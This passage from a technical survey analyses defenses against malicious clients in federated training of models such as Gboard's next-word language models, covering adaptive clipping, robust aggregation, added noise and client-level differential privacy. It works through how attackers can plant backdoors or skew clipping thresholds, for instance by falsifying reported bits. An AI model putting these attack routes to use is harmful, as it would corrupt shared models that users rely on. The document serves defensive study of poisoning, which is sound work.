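| Shakespeare text | 0.25–3.6 | 0.95 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| Stack Overflow next word | 0.30–1.6 | 0.30 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Stack Overflow classifier | 16–135 | 16 | 56.1 | 51.5 |

The range runs from the lowest 10th percentile to the highest 90th percentile during training. The median matched the best fixed threshold on five of the six tasks. On the Stack Overflow classifier, the best threshold was at the bottom of the range, so the median was too high. A fixed threshold of 27 did no better than the median. These results also weaken the case against clipping at the median. Doing so shortened half of the honest updates in each round, but with a retuned server learning rate this did little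 harm on most tasks.

### What false bits do

Andrew and colleagues designed adaptive clipping for privacy, and their experiments included no malicious clients. An attacker can lie about the bit that reports whether its update norm is below the threshold, and the effect of the lie depends on the target quantile. The calculation here does not come from their paper.

Let $a$ again be the malicious share of the clients in a round, and let $F(C)$ be the fraction of honest clients whose norm is at most $C$. If the malicious clients always send 0, the server sees a share of $(1-a)F(C)$. The threshold stops moving when this equals $\gamma$, so

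$$F(C) = \frac{\gamma}{1-a}$$

If the malicious clients always send 1, the threshold settles where $F(C) = (\gamma - a)/(1-a)$. With a target of $\gamma = 0.5$, the limits are the same as for the median, and if 20% of clients are malicious, they can move the threshold only between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of honest norms.

If the target share is 0.9 and 20% of clients are malicious and always send 0, falsely reporting that their updates exceed the threshold, no threshold can meet the target. Even when every honest update is below the threshold, the server sees a share of only 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.2, the threshold then keeps growing by a factor of $e^{0.2 \times (0.9 - 0.8)} = e^{0.02}$, or about 2%, every round. It doubles in 35 rounds, reaches 7.4 times its starting value in 100 rounds and has no upper limit, so clipping eventually stops protecting the model. If the malicious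 clients always send 1 and their share exceeds the target, as with a target of 0.1 and 20% malicious clients, the threshold instead falls by about 2% a round toward zero and training stalls.

| Malicious share of clients | Percentile of honest norms, target 0.5 | Percentile of honest norms, target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 48th to 52nd | 90th to 93rd |
| 10% | 44th to 56th | 89th to 100th |
| 20% | 37.5th to 62.5th | 87.5th to no limit |
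| 40% | 17th to 83rd | 83rd to no limit |

The fraction of clients that lie must therefore be below both $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, so a target of $\gamma = 0.5$ tolerates the most liars. To set a threshold above most honest norms, it is safer to multiply an estimate of the median by 1.5 or 2 than to track the 90th percentile.

These limits also assume that each client can send only 0 or 1. Under secure aggregation the server sees only the total, so a malicious client could submit −300 as its bit. With 30 clients, this would lower the share by about 10 and multiply the threshold by about 7 in one round. The server would need a proof that each bit is 0 or 1, just as it needs a proof that each update has a norm within the threshold.

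When the bits are valid, the threshold's slow movement limits how much malicious clients can raise it. With a target of 0.5, it can rise by at most about 10% in a round, apart from the added noise, even if every client in that round is malicious. A threshold computed from the median update norm in a single round has no such limit.

### Gboard's experience

Google used this method to train more than twenty language models for its Gboard keyboard, including those that suggest the next word. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a target of 0.5, a rate of 0.2 and the same relative amount of noise on the count as Andrew and colleagues used.

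Their training algorithm adds noise that is correlated across rounds, which requires a constant threshold. The server updates its estimate every round but therefore changes the threshold only when it restarts the noise, at round 128 and every 1,024 rounds after that. A poor value adopted at round 128 would remain in use until round 1,152.

With adaptive clipping, the German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure but do not explain it, though they say they started the threshold low on the British English model to avoid a failure caused by large initial noise. That model, trained with 6,500 clients per round, eventually matched the accuracy reached with a fixed threshold. Its estimated threshold stabilized, and they used the estimate to fix the threshold at 5.

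The Gboard team generally found that a fixed threshold gave similar or slightly better accuracy than the adaptive method and was more reliable with many clients per round. For the deployed models, they first ran the adaptive method with about 500 clients per round to estimate the threshold and tune the server learning rate, then trained with a fixed threshold and many more clients. The best threshold and learning rate were similar across Gboard's language models, so repeating the search for each language seemed unnecessary.

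Xu and colleagues aimed for accuracy and privacy, and did not test whether a fixed threshold of 5 stops attackers. Averaging over 6500 clients helps against a lone attacker, who can move the model by at most $5/6500 \approx 0.0008$ per round with a server learning rate of 1, but not against an attacker who controls a fixed share of all phones. Keeping the threshold constant while honest updates shrink still leaves the model vulnerable to the second kind of attacker.

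### Adaptive robust clipping

Some servers replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to malicious updates. A trimmed mean, for example, drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging the rest. Researchers often clip updates before applying such a rule, because clipping sometimes improves the results. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed threshold can void the rule's guarantee.

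Suppose the server wants to tolerate up to $f$ malicious clients out of $n$. A rule $F$ is robust in their sense if there is a constant $\kappa$ such that, for any updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-f} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. Since the honest clients form such a group, this means that the result may differ from the honest average only in proportion to how much honest updates differ from one another. If all honest clients agree, the result has to be exactly what they agree on.

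A fixed threshold breaks this condition for every value of $\kappa$. Suppose the threshold is 1 and all 30 clients send the same update of norm 2. Because the updates are identical, the condition allows no error. But clipping first shortens every update to norm 1, and a robust rule then returns the shortened update, so the squared error is 1.

A fixed threshold still limits how far malicious clients can push the clipped average, but it no longer guarantees that the result stays close to the honest average. In the example, the result points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be, which a higher server learning rate could correct.

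Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 10 honest clients holding very different data and 3 malicious ones. Clipping updates to a fixed threshold of 2 before taking a trimmed mean worked well when the malicious clients reversed the sign of their updates, but failed completely when they trained on wrong labels.

Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping, sorts the updates by norm and clips the $k$ longest to the norm of the next longest, where

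$$k = \left\lfloor 2\,\frac{f}{n}\,(n - f) \right\rfloor$$

With $n = 30$ and $f = 6$, $2 \times 0.2 \times 24 = 9.6$, which rounds down to $k = 9$, so the server shortens the nine longest updates to the norm of the tenth. Because $k$ is never smaller than $f$, at least one of the $k+1$ longest updates is honest, so the threshold cannot exceed the norm of the longest honest update.

The same counting as for the median gives a narrower range for the threshold in adaptive robust clipping. The threshold equals the length of the tenth longest of the 24 honest updates if the attackers send very short updates, and of the fourth longest if they send very long ones. The median would lie between about the sixteenth and the ninth longest. Adaptive robust clipping therefore shortens fewer honest updates than clipping at the median, but allows longer updates from attackers.

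Allouah and colleagues proved that this version keeps the guarantee, with $\kappa$ at most three times as large. In their experiments, clipping improved accuracy a lot when clients had very different data. On CIFAR-10 with one malicious client out of 17, it raised the lowest accuracy across five kinds of attack from 16% to 60% with the geometric median as the robust rule, and from 41% to 61% with the trimmed mean. Training without an attacker reached 70%. When clients had similar data and few were malicious, clipping made little difference.

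This evidence is indirect for a server that uses clipped averaging against backdoors, because the experiments used robust rules instead of averaging and measured overall accuracy, not backdoor accuracy. The method also needs all the norms in a round and an estimate of $f$. If there are more attackers than estimated, they may set the threshold themselves.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps draw on the recommendations of Andrew and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, with changes to allow for malicious clients.

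1. Simulate training without attackers on public data that resembles the clients' data, with about 100 clients per round. Use the one-bit method with a target of 0.5, a rate of 0.2 and a starting threshold of 0.1. Tune the client and server learning rates with clipping already switched on, since the best rates depend on it, and record the median norm in each round.

2. Compare the median norm early and late in training, ignoring the first rounds in which the threshold is still catching up. If it changes little, a fixed threshold is simpler and avoids false bits. If it falls to a third or a quarter of its earlier value, as on the digit task of Lycklama and colleagues, use a threshold that follows the median.

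3. Start with the median as the threshold. If this costs too much accuracy, multiply it by 1.5, and keep the target at 0.5 so that up to half of the clients can lie without making the threshold grow forever.

4. Set an upper and a lower limit on the threshold. The highest value from the attack-free simulation, including the multiplier, is a reasonable upper limit, because honest training did not need more. The lower limit stops attackers from shrinking the threshold until training stalls.

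5. Add malicious clients to the simulation, in the largest share the operator wants to withstand, and have them send updates that just fit the threshold. Try common inputs as well as rare ones as backdoor targets. If the attack on common inputs succeeds, lower the product $\eta C$ and measure main-task accuracy again. For rare inputs, an attacker present in every round may succeed at any threshold that still allows useful training.

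6. Train on the real clients with the chosen rule. Repeat the simulation after any change to the network, the client learning rate or the number of local passes over the data, because each of these changes the length of honest updates.

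## Adding noise, from a small amount to client-level differential privacy

Clipping limits the length of an attacker's update but not its direction, so an attacker who returns often can keep pushing the model the same way. Some servers therefore also add random noise to the average. In each round the server draws one random number per parameter from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$:

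$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k, C) + \xi_t\right), \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Whether a given $\sigma$ is large or small depends on how far one client can move the average. With equal weights that distance is $C/n$, and the ratio of the two is the noise multiplier:

$$z = \frac{\sigma}{C/n}$$

With a clipping threshold of 3 and 30 clients, one client can move the average by up to 0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then has a multiplier of 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a multiplier of 0.1. The server learning rate scales the noise and the attacker's contribution equally, so the multiplier doesn't change.

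### The test of weak differential privacy

Sun and colleagues tested noise in the digit task with a clipping threshold of 5, which alone did not stop the attack. In every round, one of the 30 clients was malicious. When the server also added independent Gaussian noise to every parameter, the backdoor became less accurate and main-task accuracy fell only slightly. They tried one noise level and did not offer a way to choose it.

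The paper is unclear about how much noise was added. The text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but the figure caption gives it as $\sigma$, the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 means a standard deviation of 0.158, which is more than six times as large. It also matters whether the server added the noise to the average or to the sum of the 30 updates, and the clipping formula doesn't specify which.

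| Meaning of 0.025 | Standard deviation | Noise multiplier, noise added to the average | Noise multiplier, noise added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.158 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.005 |

Sun and colleagues released their code as part of TensorFlow Federated, Google's software for federated learning research. TensorFlow's documentation lists the script that simulates the attack, `emnist_with_targeted_attack.py`, but not the noise setting, so anyone reusing that value would need to check the script.

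If the server added the noise to the average, 0.025 is more likely to be the standard deviation than the variance. The next-word model of McMahan and colleagues, which has 1.35 million parameters, lost little accuracy with a standard deviation of up to about 0.012 late in training and 0.024 early on, but 0.2 destroyed its accuracy. A digit classifier is a different model, but it would be surprising if a standard deviation of 0.158, the square root of 0.025, hardly affected it.

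The two meanings also give very different privacy guarantees in this setting. Suppose an observer knows that a certain client took part in a certain round, and let $\delta = 10^{-4}$. With a multiplier of 0.95, the calculated epsilon for that round is about 4. With a multiplier of 0.15 it is about 46, which means one client's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about $10^{20}$, so the guarantee is not useful.

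A noise multiplier of 0.95 would protect clients even better if the server picked them at random and kept the choice secret. With 30 of 3,383 writers in each round, epsilon would then be about 2 after 1,000 rounds. Sun and colleagues describe their noise as much smaller than a reasonable privacy guarantee needs, which fits a multiplier of 0.15 but not 0.95.

### Why noise might hinder a backdoor

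Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and an attacker wants to raise the output on one input $x$. The most effective change of length $s$ to the weights points along $x$ and raises the output by $s\lVert x \rVert$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight changes the same output by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert x \rVert$, however many weights the model has, because only the part of the noise along $x$ affects that output. In a single round, the attacker's effect on the output is therefore $s/\sigma = 1/z$ times the standard deviation of the noise's effect.

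Over many rounds the push gains on the noise. An attacker who takes part in every round and always pushes the same way moves the model by up to $sT$ in $T$ rounds. The noise is as likely to point one way as the other, so it partly cancels, and its standard deviation grows only to $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of push to noise is therefore

$$\frac{sT}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{z}$$

In the setting of Sun and colleagues, $s = 5/30 \approx 0.17$:

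| Rounds | Largest total push | Noise along the same direction, $\sigma = 0.025$ | Noise along the same direction, $\sigma = 0.158$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 0.79 | 5.0 |

An attacker who takes part less often needs much longer to overcome the noise. If the attacker takes part once every $f$ rounds, the push equals the noise after $(fz)^2$ rounds. With $f = 200$, that is 900 rounds for a multiplier of 0.15 and about 36,000 rounds for a multiplier of 0.95. An ordinary training run lasts longer than 900 rounds but not as long as 36,000.

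These figures assume that nothing undoes the attacker's push, but in the digit task honest clients could hold correctly labeled 7s of the targeted kind, and their updates would counteract it. Suppose those updates remove 10% of any displacement in each round. The attacker's total push then levels off at $0.17/0.1 = 1.7$, and the accumulated noise levels off at about $2.3\sigma$, which is 0.06 for $\sigma = 0.025$ and 0.36 for $\sigma = 0.158$. The push is 29 times as large as the noise at the smaller $\sigma$ and 4.6 times as large at the larger. If honest clients removed half of the displacement each round, the ratios would fall to about 12 and 1.8. Noise is therefore most useful against backdoors that honest training already counteracts.

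Noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 along the attacker's own direction is too small to explain why the attack weakened. But a neural network is not a weighted sum, so noise in its other parameters could matter too. In a network with a million parameters, noise with $\sigma = 0.025$ has a total norm of about 25 in every round, while most honest updates in the digit task had a norm below 2. This noise disturbs the internal features that the backdoor uses as well as those that the main task uses. The honest clients all hold ordinary digits, so their next updates repair the damage to the main task, but only the attacker's update repairs the backdoor, and clipping limits the size of that update.

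This explanation is plausible, but Sun and colleagues did not test it. They mention a conjecture that backdoors use a network's spare capacity, and they leave open how model size affects the attack. If the explanation is right, the protection depends on the network's size and design, so an operator cannot carry a noise level over from one model to another, even with the same multiplier.

### Client-level differential privacy, step by step

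McMahan and colleagues built a version of federated averaging with a full privacy guarantee. It uses the same two operations, clipping and adding noise, but fixes every quantity that the guarantee depends on.

1. The server includes each of the $K$ clients in a round independently with probability $q$, as if it tossed a weighted coin for each one. The number of participants therefore varies from round to round.
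2. Each client has a weight between 0 and 1, capped as described earlier. The weights of all $K$ clients add up to $W$, so the expected total weight in a round is $qW$.
3. Each chosen client trains on its own data and clips its change to a norm of at most $S$. It repeats the clipping after every batch, so its local model never strays further than $S$ from the model it received.
4. The server adds up the weighted updates and divides by $qW$, whatever the actual total weight in that round.
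5. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = zS/(qW)$ to every parameter of the average.
6. A program called a privacy accountant adds the round to a running record, from which it can compute epsilon at any time.

The server divides by a fixed number to limit the sensitivity, which is the largest change any one client can cause and which the noise has to cover. With a fixed denominator, adding a client changes only the sum, by at most $S$, so the sensitivity is $S/(qW)$. If the server divided by the actual total weight, an extra client would change both the sum and the denominator. McMahan and colleagues prove that the sensitivity is then at most $2S/(qW_{\min})$, where $qW_{\min}$ is the smallest denominator the server allows. Even with $W_{\min} = W$, the server would need twice as much noise for the same guarantee. The fixed denominator makes the step slightly too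 small when few clients take part and slightly too large when many do, but it worked just as well in their tests.

With $S = 15$, equal weights of 1 and 5,000 expected clients per round, one client can change the average by $15/5000 = 0.003$, so a noise multiplier of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. With 100 clients per round, the same multiplier would require 0.15, close to the level that destroyed the model's accuracy. If the system has enough clients, including more of them in each round is the main way to keep the noise from hurting accuracy without weakening the guarantee.

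Having clients train more between rounds also helps. McMahan and colleagues got a better balance of accuracy and privacy from federated averaging than from a version in which each client sends a single gradient step, because larger updates stand out more from the noise and training needs fewer rounds.

### How the accountant computes epsilon

Each round reveals a little about the clients in it, and a method called a privacy accountant adds up what all the rounds reveal. The privacy loss for a training outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with a given client's data to its probability without that data. Epsilon is a limit on this loss, and delta accounts for the small probability that the loss exceeds it.

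Adding up the worst case of every round would greatly overstate the total, because it is very unlikely that every round goes badly for the same client. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, instead limits the average of $e^{\lambda L}$, where $L$ is the privacy loss and $\lambda$ is a positive number. Write $\alpha(\lambda)$ for the logarithm of this limit in one round. These logarithms add up over rounds, so after $T$ identical rounds

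$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda > 0} \frac{T\,\alpha(\lambda) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

For a client who takes part in all $T$ rounds, $\alpha(\lambda) = \lambda(\lambda+1)/(2z^2)$. Random sampling makes $\alpha$ much smaller, because most rounds do not include the client and an observer does not know which ones do.

Choosing clients at random and keeping the choice secret greatly lowers epsilon. With 763,430 clients, 5,000 of them per round and 5,000 rounds, a client takes part about 33 times on average. If an observer knew which 33 rounds these were, the formula would give an epsilon of about 53 at a noise multiplier of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-9}$. When the choice is random and secret, McMahan and colleagues report an epsilon of 4.6.

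They also computed epsilon for systems of different sizes, with $\delta = K^{-1.1}$:

| Clients in total | Clients per round | Noise multiplier | Epsilon after 1 round | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 7.50 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 8.49 | 187 |
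| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If each round samples a thousandth of the clients, the privacy loss (epsilon) is hardly higher after 10,000 rounds than after one, but if each round samples a hundredth, epsilon reaches 8.49 after 10,000 rounds. With a billion clients, the number of rounds barely affects epsilon.

The same quantities determine how well the noise hides one malicious client. In the example with 5,000 clients per round, the largest push in a round and the standard deviation of the noise are both 0.003. Over its 33 appearances, the client can push the model by at most 0.1 in total, while the noise along the same direction grows to $0.003 \times \sqrt{5000} = 0.21$. The noise therefore often moves the model further along that direction than a lone client can. Colluding clients can add their pushes together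 while the noise stays the same, so epsilon limits a group of attackers much less than a single one.

### What the privacy guarantee cost

McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model on Reddit posts from 763,430 users, with 1,600 words or word-like tokens from each user. The figures below are for 5,000 rounds, a noise multiplier of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-9}$. Accuracy is the share of words that the model predicts correctly on its first guess.

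| Standard deviation of noise | Threshold | Expected clients per round | Epsilon with 763,430 users | Epsilon with 100 million users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 17.62% |
| 0.003 | 15 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 17.49% |
| 0.006 | 10 | 1,667 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 17.04% |
| 0.012 | 15 | 1,250 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 16.33% |

Adding enough noise for an epsilon of 4.6 lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Training a model on public posts instead of text typed on phone keyboards had lowered it by 2.5 points, so privacy noise can reduce accuracy less than replacing private data with public data.

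The main drawback was the extra computation. The model without noise reached 17.5% accuracy in 4,120 rounds with 100 users each, or 412,000 user updates. The private model needed 4,980 rounds with 5,000 users each, or 24.9 million updates, about 60 times as many. A company with millions of idle phones may be able to run that many updates. A group of 20 hospitals cannot recruit more clients, so it has to accept more noise or a weaker guarantee.

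The accuracies in the table are estimates. Runs with thousands of users per round took a lot of computation, so McMahan and colleagues trained with 100 users per round and the listed noise, then computed the epsilon that the larger number of users would have given. They checked this shortcut once, with noise of 0.012 and a threshold of 15, and the runs with 100 and 1,250 users per round had almost identical accuracy throughout. The column for 100 million users is calculated for a dataset they did not have.

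Noise did more harm later in training, when the remaining improvements were small. A server can lower the threshold and the noise together, which keeps the noise multiplier and the privacy loss per round the same. Thresholds of 10 to 12.6 with noise of 0.006 to 0.0076 worked well early in training, but after 4,885 rounds a threshold of 7.9 with noise of 0.0048 worked better. The same schedule suits a defense against poisoning, since a fixed threshold constrains attackers least late in training.

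### Why phones need a different kind of noise

The privacy accountant's figures hold only if the server samples clients at random, which it cannot do when the clients are phones. Phones are available only when they are plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, which depends on their owners' habits and the time of day. According to Xu and colleagues, Google trained production language models with differentially private federated averaging in 2020 and tested them for memorized text, but could not state a formal privacy guarantee.

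Without random sampling, independent noise in every round must be larger to give the same privacy guarantee. Gboard instead uses DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which Kairouz and colleagues published in 2021. Its noise in each round partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds.

The model after $t$ rounds depends on the sum of all average updates so far. If the server adds independent noise each round, this sum contains $t$ draws of noise. DP-FTRL instead attaches each draw to a block of consecutive rounds whose length is a power of two, and covers the first $t$ rounds with as few blocks as possible. After 7 rounds the blocks are rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so the sum contains three draws. After 8 rounds a single block covers all the rounds, and the server replaces the three draws with one. After 1,000 rounds the sum contains six draws, for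 blocks of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 rounds.

The drawback is that each update now belongs to several blocks, and each block reveals something about it. In 1,000 rounds, an update can be in ten blocks, one for each power-of-two length from 1 to 512. To give the same privacy, each draw must therefore have $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the standard deviation of independent noise.

The trade-off is still worthwhile. With Gboard's settings of 6,500 clients per round, a clipping threshold of 5 and a noise multiplier of 7, each draw has a standard deviation of $7 \times 5/6500 = 0.0054$. After 1,000 rounds, the six draws together have a standard deviation of 0.013. Independent noise giving the same protection to a phone that takes part once would have reached 0.054. These figures are for the simplest version of the method, without the server learning rate or momentum.

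DP-FTRL's smaller accumulated noise helps accuracy but makes it harder to hide the influence of a persistent attacker. A malicious phone that takes part in every round could push the model by up to $1000 \times 5/6500 = 0.77$ in 1,000 rounds, which is 58 times the accumulated noise under DP-FTRL and 14 times that under the equivalent independent noise. A phone that takes part twice can push the model by only 0.0015, far below the noise under either method.

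### The privacy levels that Gboard reached

Because DP-FTRL doesn't use random sampling, its guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. A timer on the phone keeps it from joining again for 48 to 144 hours in most of the tasks that Xu and colleagues list. The number of available phones also limits the gap between a phone's turns. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the same phone must return after about 153 rounds on average, so a long training run cannot reach a strong guarantee.

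Xu and colleagues state most of their guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which has a single parameter $\rho$. A smaller $\rho$ means more privacy, and the $\rho$ values for separate releases add up. A client that contributes at most $j$ clipped updates to a block adds $j^2/(2z^2)$ to $\rho$ for that block.

For example, the US English model trained for 1,360 rounds with a noise multiplier of 7, and no phone took part more than twice or returned within 622 rounds. In the worst case, both of a phone's updates fall within the first 1,024 rounds. The 1,024-round block contains both updates and contributes $2^2 = 4$ to the sum. Each update also belongs to ten shorter blocks that don't contain the other, and each of these contributes 1. The result is $(4 + 10 + 10)/(2 \times 7^2) = 0.245$, which agrees with the published value of 0.25.

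| Gboard next-word model | Rounds | Estimated phones | Most times one phone took part | Fewest rounds in between | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 15 million | 2 | 622 | 0.25 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 3,600 | 16.6 million | 3 | 909 | 0.45 |
| German | 930 | 3.24 million | 4 | 212 | 0.48 |
| Indian English | 1,290 | 7.72 million | 6 | 170 | 1.14 |
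| European Portuguese | 530 | 0.83 million | 8 | 54 | 1.86 |

The standard conversion from $\rho$ to $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, it gives an epsilon of at most about 5 for the US English model and 15 for the European Portuguese one. Xu and colleagues directly report epsilons from 5.13 to 9.56 for the models that re-rank candidate words during typing. All of these models have a smaller $\rho$ than the US Census Bureau's, which was above 2.6.

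The Gboard team first looked for the largest noise multiplier that still gave acceptable accuracy in small simulations on public data. They then raised the multiplier and the number of clients by the same factor, which leaves the noise in the average unchanged. On more than three language tasks, training with 500 clients and a multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same final accuracy as 6,500 clients and a multiplier of 7. Since $\rho$ is inversely proportional to the square of the multiplier, the larger run had a $\rho$ roughly 170 times smaller for the same pattern of participation. Pretraining on public web text also reduced training by about 1,000 rounds.

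In live tests in five European languages, the private neural networks raised the share of correct next-word suggestions by 8% to 12% over older models that counted short word sequences. In US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, where the older models were neural networks without a privacy guarantee, accuracy rose by 0.1% to 0.4%, though US users picked the suggestions slightly less often. Xu and colleagues announced that every future Gboard language model would need differential privacy. They also suggested newer forms of correlated noise as a way to train with fewer clients per round. Google Research's *Parfait* describes a public code collection used in the company's federated learning research and production.

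These figures mean less for a server that expects attackers, because the guarantee covers only well-behaved clients, not a modified phone that ignores its timer. The figures also exclude the privacy lost in tuning the settings.

### Who adds the noise

In all the systems above, the server adds the noise, an arrangement called central differential privacy. In the usual setup, described in TensorFlow's tutorial *Differential Privacy in TFF*, clients clip their updates before sending them, and the server adds noise to the sum before averaging. Clients have to trust the server to add the noise and discard the exact sum. Gboard assumes that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn about clients' data, and it combined the noise with secure aggregation for two models.

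Secure aggregation works on whole numbers, so each phone scales up its clipped update and rounds it randomly. The rounding can make the update slightly longer than the clipping threshold. Xu and colleagues therefore computed the privacy guarantee with a slightly larger threshold than the one the phones used.

Clients who do not trust the server can add noise to their own updates before sending them, which is local differential privacy. This protects each update even from the server, but it needs far more noise in total. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 15, 5,000 clients and a multiplier of 1, each client needs noise with a standard deviation of at least 15 to hide its update by itself. Averaging over 5,000 clients reduces this to $15/\sqrt{5000} = 0.21$, which is 71 times the 0.003 that the server would have added and about the level that ruined the Reddit model.

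Secure aggregation allows a compromise called distributed noise. Each client adds a small share of the noise, with a standard deviation of $15/\sqrt{5000} = 0.21$, and the server sees only the sum. The summed noise has a standard deviation of 15, or 0.003 in the average over 5000 clients, the same as if the server had added it. A client's share is too small to protect its update alone, but nobody else sees that update individually.

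Malicious clients can leave out their noise under either arrangement. With distributed noise, this slightly weakens the honest clients' privacy protection. If 20% of the clients add none, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by about 11%, which an operator can offset by having each client add a little more.

The norm limit is harder to enforce when clients add the noise themselves. In a model with 1.35 million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 per parameter has a norm of about 246. A server that checked the submitted updates against a threshold of 15 would reject every honest client. If it raised the threshold to 250, an attacker who added no noise could send an update more than 16 times as large as the clipping rule allows. With local noise of 15 per parameter, honest submissions would have norms of around 17,000. Clients would have to prove that their updates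 without the noise are within the limit. With central noise, the server can check the updates directly or check a proof of their norm.

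## What differential privacy guarantees against malicious clients

Client-level differential privacy limits how much a given client can change the outcome of training. Its guarantee is defined over whole training runs with and without that client, so it includes how honest clients respond to the shifted model. Clipping alone does not limit the outcome, because it does not bound those responses.

### One malicious client

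Suppose an attacker wants the model to contain a certain backdoor. Let $S$ be the set of all models that contain it, and let $p_0$ be the probability that training produces one of them when the attacker's client is absent. If training satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, the probability with the client present is

$$p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon = 1$ and we ignore $\delta$, a backdoor that would appear in 1% of runs without the attacker appears in at most 2.7% of runs with the attacker. This bound holds for any update the attacker sends, because the privacy proof relies only on the clipped update's norm, not on how the client computed it. It also holds if the attacker adapts to the models it receives, because the limit for each round holds whatever happened in earlier rounds.

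Clipping without noise gives no such limit. If training were deterministic, the run with the attacker would always produce one model and the run without the attacker would always produce another. A set $S$ containing only the first model would then have probability 1 with the attacker and 0 without, however close the two models were.

The guarantee is relative to a run in which the client is absent. Comparing with a run in which the same client is honest takes two steps, removing the honest client and then adding the malicious one, so the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{2\varepsilon}$.

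### Colluding clients

For $k$ malicious clients, add them one at a time and write $p_j$ for the probability of $S$ when $j$ of them take part. Each addition obeys the definition, so $p_j \le e^{\varepsilon} p_{j-1} + \delta$. With two clients this gives

$$p_2 \le e^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta\right) + \delta = e^{2\varepsilon} p_0 + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

and with $k$ clients the delta terms form a geometric series:

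$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} p_0 + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

This property is called group privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, three clients can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 20, and delta grows by a factor of 11. At $\varepsilon = 4.6$, the level of McMahan and colleagues' private language model, the factor for two clients is about 9,900. An outcome that would occur once in 10,000 runs without the attackers could occur almost every time with them, so the guarantee gives practically no protection.

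| Epsilon | Malicious clients | Factor | Limit for an outcome with probability 1% without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 5 | 148 | none |
| 4.6 | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 4.6 | 2 | 9,900 | none |

The limit depends on the number of malicious clients, not their share of all clients. Gboard's US English model drew on about 15 million phones, so an attacker who controls 0.01% of them controls 1,500. Keeping the factor to 20 for that many clients would require an epsilon of 0.002, while that model's epsilon was about 5.

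### Limits on how well an attack can work

The same reasoning applies to averages. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, studied an attacker who changes $k$ training examples and wants to minimize some cost, such as the model's error on chosen inputs with chosen labels. The attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the random numbers drawn. If $J_0$ is the expected cost without the attack and $J_k$ the expected cost with it, then with $\delta = 0$

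$$J_k \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J_0 \quad \text{if costs are never negative}, \qquad J_k \ge e^{k\varepsilon} J_0 \quad \text{if they are never positive}$$

Both versions apply to a backdoor if privacy holds at the client level and $k$ counts clients. The first limits how far the attack's failure rate can fall. The second, which treats successes as negative costs, limits how far its success rate can rise. Suppose the clean model gives the attacker's answer on 5% of the chosen inputs. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one malicious client can raise the expected success rate to at most 14%, and two clients to at most 37%. With three clients the limit is 95%, so the guarantee offers little protection.

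An attacker must change at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ examples to reduce the cost by a factor of $\tau$. A tenfold reduction requires changing at least 3 examples at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 24 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The protection is weaker when $\delta$ is positive, and enough poisoned examples may then reduce the cost to zero.

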